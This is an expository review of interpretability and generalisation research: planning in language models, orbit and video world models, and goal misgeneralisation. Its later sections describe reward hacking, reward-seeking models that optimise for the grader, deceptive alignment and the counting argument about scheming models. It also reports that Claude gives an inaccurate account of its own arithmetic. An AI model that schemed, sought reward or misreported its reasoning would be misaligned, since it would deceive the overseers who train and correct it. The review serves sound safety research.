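To measure each part's influence, the researchers trained a network and then repeated the run with the same random choices. At every step they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. They applied this method to networks that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others do not. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part:

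| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two influences are positive. The network represents these squares, but less well than it represents other squares. This helps explain why earlier researchers found its representation of the board unreliable for positions that allow the same legal moves.

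Pre-caching also matters for language. On simple children's stories, small models trained with the pre-cached part blocked had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary training. These losses are roughly equivalent to choosing among 27 and 13 equally likely tokens, respectively. Probes for parts of speech and other simple grammar worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the extra loss came from something more complex.

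Rofin and colleagues could not retrain a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, so they removed features from it one at a time and calculated

Q = change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

Features with very high or very low Q were disproportionately about code and other formal text. Surprisingly, features with a high Q contributed less than others to forecasts of upcoming tokens based on the model's internal activity. The paper concludes that such forecasts work mainly because features useful for predicting the next token tend to be useful for nearby tokens too, not because the model plans. This objection doesn't apply to the rhyme experiment, because changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

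### What a low loss guarantees and what training can miss

The theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* concerns test programs that read a text so far, examine the next k tokens and output 0 or 1. A program's advantage, α, is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's text than for real text. If a program has an advantage, the model can be improved by multiplying the probability of each continuation the program flags by e^(−α) and rescaling. The proof shows that this lowers the loss per token by at least

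α² / 4k

If a test program has an advantage of 0.1 over 10 tokens, a slightly larger network could incorporate it and reduce the loss by at least 0.01/40 = 0.00025. So if the best slightly larger network does not reduce the loss by that much, no such program exists, and developers don't need to know which test they are defending against.

The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which pass a working memory from token to token, but not to transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each network size and that the text so far comes from the training distribution. It also limits the size of the test programs. The network stays reasonably small, but the paper's bound on its computing time grows faster than exponentially with k. Allowing this much computing time matters for problems such as factoring large numbers, where a small program can check an answer that is very hard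 to find. According to the paper, language models of a fixed size will fail to factor numbers above some threshold.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which training falls far short of the best solution. The network receives a list of connections that form a star, with several arms leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the end, because each point on the arm has only one predecessor. The difficulty comes from teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the network the correct preceding tokens while it predicts each new one. Once the network has the first point on the arm, it can find every later point by looking up the next connection, without planning.

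After a network has learned this shortcut, only the first point still requires it to find the whole route. If the route has five steps and the network has 10 possible operations for each step, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one scores no better than a random one. Networks trained on 200,000 examples, including a version of GPT-2 pretrained on text, found the right path in new stars about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers forced a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

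The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards. Hiding the true answer during training also worked on some of the easier stars. So the objective had a good solution that the networks could have learned, but training failed to reach it. This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described. It does not contradict the later theorem, which assumes that training has found the lowest loss.

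Researchers have since proposed objectives that reward looking further ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), for example, trains the model to predict its own next hidden state, so that it learns a summary of the text that predicts what follows as well as the full text would. Two other changes affect the argument more. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own first step, so the model gets no reward if that step is bad, and reasoning models can work out a route in writing before they answer. The planned rhymes show that the failure on stars does not extend to every task that requires looking ahead.

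### If every feature lowers the loss

A sceptic could say that these features show no gap between the training objective and the model's algorithms, because each one exists to reduce prediction error. Planning helps a model predict rhymed verse, counting helps it predict line breaks, and even features that are useless now can help later. This largely answers fears of goal mismatch, since none of these experiments found a model pursuing anything that conflicts with prediction.

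The objection doesn't remove the description gap, because very different procedures can lower the loss. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found another way to finish a couplet in Qwen-3 models, an open family from Alibaba. The 14-billion-parameter model begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that detect this position direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyming sound from there. Claude's planning and this late copying both help predict poems, so an observer can't tell from their usefulness which one a model has learned. The models also differ in size, data and post-training, so this is a less clean case of underdetermination than the shuffle networks.

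Claude's arithmetic is another example. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and finds the last digit along another, then combines them. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is not the method it used. The correct sum and the school explanation are both good predictions of human text, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that training can produce them through separate processes.

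### Planning in larger and smaller models

Most of these investigations study a single model or toy networks, so they cannot test whether the gap widens with capability. Studies of planning are the main exception. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model needs some representation of "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" sentences rose with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

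Removing the features for the planned word made successful models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them fivefold often corrected the mistakes of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests these models already had part of the mechanism. The model family was much weaker at planning whole lines. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

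In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report more planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by adding a fixed pattern of activity at a single token. They then deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the remaining text. If the line still tends to end in the intended rhyme, the remaining words must have prepared for it. All the models did better than chance, including base models, so pretraining alone can produce some planning. Scores generally rose with model size and post-training.

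Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so their disagreement about couplets is partly about what counts as planning. A line that ends "bathed in a golden light" passes the deletion test even if the model planned only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of such short-range planning, mostly in their larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to compare how well the rhyme can be read at the newline and at the first word after it. In Google's Gemma-3 family, accuracy was higher at the newline, by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. This trend agrees with the intervention results, though the evidence for it comes only from probes.

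Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late as models grow because it is hard to learn, so models first exhaust simpler ways of reducing the loss. That fits the premise that lowering the loss eventually favors more elaborate procedures. Line-break counting does not depend on size in this way. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can do it, and Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* that size alone does not determine how well open models do it.

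For rhymes, the description gap seems to widen with size, at least up to about 30 billion parameters, because an account of a larger model has to include a plan as well as a rhyming sound. Over the same range, the models' verse becomes easier to predict because larger models rhyme more consistently. An observer who expects the second line to rhyme, because couplets in the training text do, will be right more often about a larger model.

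## What models trained to predict motion and video compute

Physicists know the laws that produce a planet's orbit, so researchers can check whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned those laws. They can't do the same for rhyming couplets, because nobody can write down the process that produces one.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit).

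Kepler could also predict orbits very well in the seventeenth century, by treating them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

To find out whether the network had anything like this law, the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the network's forces at the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

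F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample.

These formulas probably don't describe what the network computes. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and it will return an odd one if the numbers are erratic. The disagreement is good evidence that the network lacks Newton's law, but it does little to show what the network has instead.

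The network probably didn't fail only because the orbits lacked information about the planets' masses. When the sun is far heavier than the planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the orbits contain almost no information about it. But in the test on our solar system, the researchers had rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression again failed to recover the law.

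### The inductive bias probe

The force test is one case of a general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't look at internal activity. It gives the network many small new tasks and examines how the network fills in the cases that the examples leave open:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which specifies the state that each input leads to. In the board game Othello, each sequence of moves leads to a board.
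2. Make a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by assigning each board a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 datasets and compare the answers.

There is often no correct answer for an unseen board, so the method doesn't measure accuracy. It measures whether the network treats the board as what matters:

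respecting state = share of same-state pairs that get the same answer

distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same answer

A network that always output 1 would respect state perfectly but distinguish no states, so the probe needs both numbers. The paper rescales them so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same design without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves did not make this network more likely to use the board in new tasks, although its top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. Networks did better on the simpler task of tracking a position on a short line, but their scores fell as the researchers added positions to the line.

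The Othello networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the board often had wrong pieces but exactly the right legal moves. Rofin and colleagues similarly found that a network represents squares less well if they don't affect the next move. One might expect this from the objective, which scores only the next move. The objective was a better guide to what this network represented than the assumption that good predictions require a complete model of the game.

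### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to design choices and changed them one at a time. They describe the changes as three inductive biases.

The first is *spatial smoothness*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Earth's orbit is about 140 bins across. Each token starts with a random internal vector, so before training, the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant ones. The network needs accurate positions to work out a planet's distance from the sun, but Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. A linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

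In small experiments with simple waves, the error in this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The simpler remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

A network that outputs continuous coordinates needs *spatial stability*, because it makes small errors that grow when it continues from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but still scored the network on the true next position, so it learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every data size. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens when there was a lot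 of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred tokens.

The network still didn't represent forces accurately until the researchers added *temporal locality*, by limiting how far back it could look. Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet orbits the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one step earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this pull, but a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow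 the curve.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity:

| Positions the network sees | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Error over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

As with the arithmetic networks, the same objective led to different algorithms, but here the researchers knew which design choice made the difference and could set it in advance. The network with the ellipses was also the better predictor, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Selecting for low error would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force method would work in situations very unlike the training data, but they didn't test this. Their probes show that the networks contain these quantities but don't establish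 that the networks use them.

Networks sometimes find a physicist's method without such restrictions. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, summarises a study of transformers trained on data from oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The transformers internally computed the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate where such a system will be at a later time.

### Physical quantities inside video models

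A network trained on orbits receives the planets' positions directly, whereas a video model has to extract everything from pixels. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of video encoders, which are networks that turn a clip into an internal description. V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting its own description of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE v2 learned by filling in missing pixels.

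The researchers trained probes on each layer to tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the layers. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. An object's speed could be read from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion could only be read from the depth at which the probes began to distinguish impossible videos from possible ones.

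A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game, stores a few variables for each object and uses them for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues found a different arrangement:

| In a physics engine | In the video encoders |
|---|---|
| Velocity and acceleration are linked step by step | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| The same variables serve every physical question | Direction and impossibility have almost no representation in common |
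| Two numbers are enough for direction in a plane | Direction is spread over 40 to 50 dimensions |

Changing the model's internal activity along a single dimension left the direction read by a probe more than 80° from the target. Changing all the relevant dimensions together brought it within half a degree. Because a probe measured the result, this shows how the model stores direction, but not how it uses it. Ablation gives better evidence of use. Suppressing attention to nearby moments at the critical depth cut accuracy on impossible videos from 78% to 52%, but cut accuracy at recognising objects in still pictures only from 34% to 30%.

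Most video generators have yet another objective, diffusion, in which they learn to remove noise that has been added to a video. After training, they can turn pure noise into a new video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators approximately backwards, from an existing video to noise, and probed their activity along the way. The probes distinguished plausible from implausible videos with an average accuracy of 81% in the best generator, compared with 71% in a V-JEPA 2 encoder. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input reached only 50%, so the generators' own computation made this information readable. In videos of a thrown ball, probes could also recover the ball's starting position and speed.

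Yet generators of this kind often produce videos that break the same laws. This may be partly because the probes tested a different ability. They were applied to finished clips, which already contained the evidence of any violation. A model can detect that a ball has passed through a wall without being able to predict from the first frame that it should bounce. Esmati and colleagues also found that the layers where plausibility was easiest to read were not the ones where adding noise most reduced the generated video's plausibility.

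### What the training loss responds to

A model's training objective may hardly measure the physical information the model contains. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested the common assumption that a video model's prediction error shows how physically surprising an event is. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so each motion was possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

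V-JEPA 2's prediction error depended on the kind of motion rather than on whether the motion was physically possible. Its average error was higher when a ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so the error was lower for a ball that fell through a solid platform than for one that landed on it. The researchers set an error threshold for calling a video impossible, and that threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos.

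*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to 12 video generators. It paired physically valid videos with matching invalid ones and counted a failure whenever a generator's loss on the invalid video was at least as low as on the valid one. Guessing would fail on 50% of pairs. The best generator, Hunyuan T2V, failed on 43.6% on average, and the worst on 60.8%. Hunyuan T2V's failure rate varied widely between tasks. It was 22% for pendulums and 77% for waving cloth.

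### The Flip Test

These tests score a model on existing videos. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives video models one frame and has them generate what happens next. It uses situations where a small change reverses the outcome, such as a box with its centre of mass just inside or just past the edge of a table. A model that generates a convincing video of the box falling in both cases would do well on a test of realism, but its prediction would be wrong for the box with its centre of mass inside the edge.

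The test has three levels and 1,680 starting frames from 10 simulated and 15 real-world tasks, which include toppling stacks, balls in pipes, seesaws and dominoes. Many of the real-world frames are photographs edited so that only the decisive detail differs. Each of 11 models generated a video from a frame and a prompt that named the possible outcomes but not the rule that decides between them. Two AI judges recorded which outcome each video showed, ignoring whether it was realistic.

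There are 300 pairs of nearly identical frames with opposite outcomes, and a model has to get both frames right to solve a pair. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs, while guessing would solve 25%. It solved 31.3% of the real-world pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones. No model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs, and none solved any of the simulated box pairs.

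**Controls.** A model could pass some pairs just by reacting to every small change. Luo and colleagues therefore made groups of four frames, at equal steps of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the tipping point. Only the middle step crosses it. The measure is

selective sensitivity = flip rate on the middle step − average flip rate on the outer steps

A model that tracks the box should change its prediction only on the middle step. All 11 models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and none of these scores was clearly different from zero.

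The remaining 480 frames form sweeps that move through the tipping point in 30 small steps per scene. Ideally, the predicted chance of a fall would jump from 0 to 1 as the box crosses the edge. For the three video models the researchers tested at this level, the predicted chance differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides of the tipping point, even though some frames were far from it.

The frames contained the necessary information. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in text, scored +0.46 on the controls. Another, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 87% of the real-world pairs directly. When it could write code to measure the picture, it solved 93% and got over 99% of the sweep frames right. In a version that also rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator, the simulation changed the answer in only 4 of 761 cases. The physics was easy once the model had done the difficult work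 of measuring the scene.

The researchers also put the correct outcome in the prompt to test whether the video models could show it. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and all the other models improved too. So the main problem was working out what would happen, although even the best model failed to show the stated outcome in both videos for about a quarter of the pairs. This experiment used one judge instead of two, which made the scoring slightly more lenient, but that explains only a small part of the rise.

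### How a model can score below chance

A score below 25% may look like evidence that the models had the physics backwards, but a simple bias is enough to produce it. Suppose a model ignores the position of the box and makes it fall with probability p in each video. It solves a pair only if the box stays in one particular video and falls in the other:

chance of solving a pair = p × (1 − p)

This is 25% when p is 0.5, and lower for any other value. A model that makes the box fall 95% of the time would solve under 5% of pairs, and one that always makes it fall would solve none. Luo and colleagues also counted a pair as wrong if a video was unclear or the judges disagreed, which lowered the scores further.

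Adding up their results for all 11 models gives 1,650 attempts at each kind of pair:

| Result | Simulated | Real-world |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 857 | 912 |
| Outcomes differ but are wrong* | 42 | 55 |
| Unclear, or the judges disagreed | 691 | 376 |

*Nearly all of these are the right two outcomes on the wrong frames.

The models mostly failed by showing the same future twice. But when they showed different outcomes for a real-world pair, they were right in 307 of 362 cases, or 85%, compared with about half for guessing. So the models respond to something relevant in real scenes, even though they rarely change their prediction. Luo and colleagues suggest that familiar visual cues help, such as a cup visibly hanging over an edge. In the simulated pairs, where such cues are weaker, the models were right in 60 of 102 cases, not much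 better than guessing.

The test has limits. Each model made only one video per frame. In a sample of 600 videos, one of the judges agreed with human labels 79% of the time. Most tasks involve rigid objects and a single decisive quantity. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a benchmark of longer everyday processes such as a glass filling with water, also found that video models mostly fail to change the scene as expected.

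### Plausible video and correct prediction

A model may compute more or less than its task appears to need, so someone who reasoned from the training objective could have been wrong about these models in either direction. Generators represent whether the events in a video are possible, although removing noise from the video doesn't seem to require this. When they predict what a box will do, their predictions hardly depend on its centre of mass, which the task does seem to require.

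The second error comes partly from treating "produce a plausible video" and "predict what will happen" as the same objective. They coincide at the limit, where a model's probabilities for every possible continuation exactly match those in the real world and its boxes fall when they should. But the loss pushes a model only weakly toward that limit. As an invented example, suppose one training clip in 1,000 depends on a near-balance of this kind, and the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5. Learning to predict it perfectly would reduce the loss on that clip by −log 0.5 = 0.693, or about 0.0007 per clip on average. A tiny improvement in how the model handles textures or lighting, which appear in every clip, could easily reduce the average loss by more.

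Text prompts may weaken the incentive further. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator that shows an apple falling may be following the scene's physics or just the prompt. If captions in the training data often reveal how a clip ends, a generator can learn to draw the ending without learning to infer it from the picture. This could explain the large improvement when Luo and colleagues stated the outcome, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

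They conclude that next-frame prediction, as developers currently use it, does not require a model to extract the exact physical state. Their results only partly support this, because the video models differ from the vision-language models in data and design as well as in objective. Several are diffusion models, and some of these process all the frames of a clip together instead of predicting each from the earlier ones. The orbit experiments are clearer evidence, because Liu and colleagues kept the objective the same and changed the input available to the network.

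### The flat trend with size

According to the argument for a widening gap, lowering the loss eventually requires modeling what produced the data. For example, a predictor has to learn that the ground stops a falling rock. If larger video models were doing this, they should do better on the Flip Test. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super solved 41 of the 300 pairs and the smaller Cosmos3-Nano solved 32, a difference that could be due to chance. A version of the Wan2.2 model with extra training on reasoning solved 14.0%, the same as the original.

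Other evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Yuan and colleagues report that physical understanding improves with model capacity, but the comparisons within model families disagree. Wan2.1 got 48.0% of pairs wrong at 1.3 billion parameters and 43.8% at 14 billion, while CogVideoX got 48.2% wrong at 2 billion and 49.8% at 5 billion. Joseph and colleagues found the same sharp transition in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, but not reliably in the smaller versions of VideoMAE. Esmati and colleagues got the clearest signal of plausibility from the smallest of three generators, though the generators also differed in design.

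The prediction shortfall on the Flip Test is large but doesn't grow with model size. Suppose an observer assumes that a model trained to predict video will predict the future correctly, and gives it a 90% chance of solving each pair. The observer's Brier score would be 0.72 for Cosmos3-Nano and 0.70 for the larger Cosmos3-Super, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

This is evidence against a gap that widens automatically as developers make models larger. It is weaker evidence about a gap that widens with capability, because the larger video models were hardly better at this task. The vision-language models were much better, but they were trained differently. For the version that measured the picture with code, the same 90% forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.06 on the real-world pairs. An observer could predict that version's answers from the physics of the scene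 without knowing how it took its measurements.

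## When training shapes goals

The video models in the Flip Test often showed the wrong future for a box, but their errors weren't directed at any goal. A model with a learned goal can fail more dangerously, by using its abilities to bring about the wrong result. For safety, the goal is therefore the most important part of a learned algorithm. A delivery robot that can't open doors causes little trouble outside its own corridor, but one that opens doors well while looking for the wrong thing can get into every room.

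*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail off-distribution. In a capability failure, the agent's skills don't carry over to the new situation. In goal misgeneralisation, they do, but the agent uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues wrote the two possible goals in their maze example as reward functions:

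O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

The developers reward the first. Both give the same number in every training maze, and they come apart only in other mazes:

| Maze | Reward for an agent that seeks doors | Reward for an agent that seeks red things |
|---|---|---|
| Red door, nothing else red | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door, red chair | 1 | 0 |
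| Red door, red chair closer to the start | 1 | 0 if it stops at the chair |

After 10,000 mazes of the first kind, both agents would have a perfect record, so training would not have corrected either goal, and another 10,000 would not change that. Methods that infer a goal from behaviour can't tell the agents apart on these mazes either, because both take the same routes. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent robustly aligned if its goal also agrees with the objective in new environments, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree only on the training data.

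The objective can also be wrong. Suppose the developers want the agent to find a way out of the building, and reward it for reaching doors because exits have doors. An agent that seeks doors has exactly the goal that the reward reinforces, but it will still go into cupboards, because they have doors too. We therefore need to compare what the developers intend, what the reward measures and what the model pursues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for a stated goal that is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. Its example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

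### CoinRun

The red-door maze was a thought experiment in 2019, but Langosco and colleagues later produced a real case with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. In a separate demonstration, they changed the picture's contrast and the agent could no longer play properly, which is a capability failure.

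In their account of the project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe two sources of error. The CoinRun agent learned a simple rule about its own actions, "move right", instead of learning to pursue the reward. In one of their maze experiments, several visible features marked the goal, as redness and being a door do in the imaginary maze, so the agent could learn to follow the wrong one.

Calling "move right" a goal may overstate what the CoinRun agent learned. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires only that an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it keeps acting capably towards what looks like a different end. The agent doesn't have to search or plan. CoinRun shows that an agent can competently head for the wrong place, but not that training produced a learned optimiser.

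Putting the coin in a random place in only a couple of percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would have fitted those levels as well as "get the coin" does, but the agents learned to get the coin. Developers can also have an adversary search for levels that expose a wrong goal by choosing those with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that choosing the levels where the agent earns least is less reliable, because some levels offer little reward to any agent, such as those where the coin is out of reach.

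*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the CoinRun design to language models. The researchers rewarded models for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but an answer's position was correlated with whether it was correct, so a model could earn reward by learning about positions instead of the subject. This training decoupled the models' written reasoning from the answers they selected, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training. As in CoinRun, the reward was accurate and the fault was in the training examples.

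Language models are trained on several objectives in sequence, which makes their goals harder to predict. According to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of reward-based training stages affects behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 new environments.

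### Good scores with several explanations

The CoinRun agent had no information about its own training. A capable language model has read a great deal about how developers train and test models, which gives it new ways to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking if it works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

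A coding model that always writes programs that pass the tests might be aiming to give the user a working program. It might instead be aiming for a high score, with the working program as a means. Or it might have some other aim that it could pursue later, and score well now so that training doesn't change that aim, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A weak model couldn't use the second or third strategy because it couldn't predict the grader well enough. A model that understands its training can use all three, and you can no longer tell from its score which one it is using.

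Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed the wrong goal because "move right" then earned less than "get the coin". The same remedy doesn't work on a reward-seeking model, because every situation that developers add to training comes with a grader, and the model does what that grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that a wider range of training tasks may not be enough to remove the goal of seeking reward.

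Even perfect grading may not solve the problem. For example, a model might be trained to report whether a diamond is still in a vault, with an engineer labeling its answers by looking through a camera. If the labels are always correct, two goals would earn full marks: reporting where the diamond is, and reporting what the engineer will conclude. These goals lead to different answers only when a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same behaviors are best for both. It proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other situations, but it doesn't give a probability for this outcome.

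Greater capability also eliminates some wrong goals. A language model that aimed only at good grammar would predict text worse than one that aimed at prediction, so further training should remove that goal. This leaves a smaller set of goals that all score well, so their scores can't distinguish them. A capable agent also tends to correct its mistaken beliefs about the world but not its mistaken goals. If it is wrong about how a door handle works, the door stays shut and it can try something else. But an agent that seeks red things has no reason to change its goal when it reaches a red chair, because it got what it was seeking.

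The argument is a good reason to expect high scores to become weaker evidence about a model's goal as the model grows more capable. To say which goal the model probably has, we need to know which goals training favours.

### Counting goals

One attempt to answer this is the counting argument, from AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's strict version of the argument compares how many goals would lead schemers and non-schemers to earn high reward. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, whereas nearly any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore "more" schemers that earn high reward, and other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

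Carlsmith prefers a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Far more functions memorise the training data and fail elsewhere than generalise correctly, so the same reasoning predicts that networks will nearly always fail on new data. They take the addition of two numbers of up to four digits as an example. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

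19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

One experiment used 992 training problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right, and the training data lower the exponent by only around 4,267. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to new problems, so by the counting argument the trained networks should have failed to generalise, but they did generalise. The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions, whereas wider networks usually generalise better.

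Real networks can learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks got almost every training example right but performed close to chance on the rest. Their weights were often near those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training passed many such solutions without settling on one, so the number of bad solutions predicted the result very poorly.

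*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrates the general difficulty with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He asked how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Nothing in the question favours one method. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how we list the goals, and training doesn't sample from any such list.

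A commenter on the post answered that almost any reasonable list of possible goals would contain few that are good for people, unless someone had built that result into the list. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce something without legs, but evolution produces legs all the time. Whether harmlessness is as easy to select for as legs is an open question. The author accepts that counting goals provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works.

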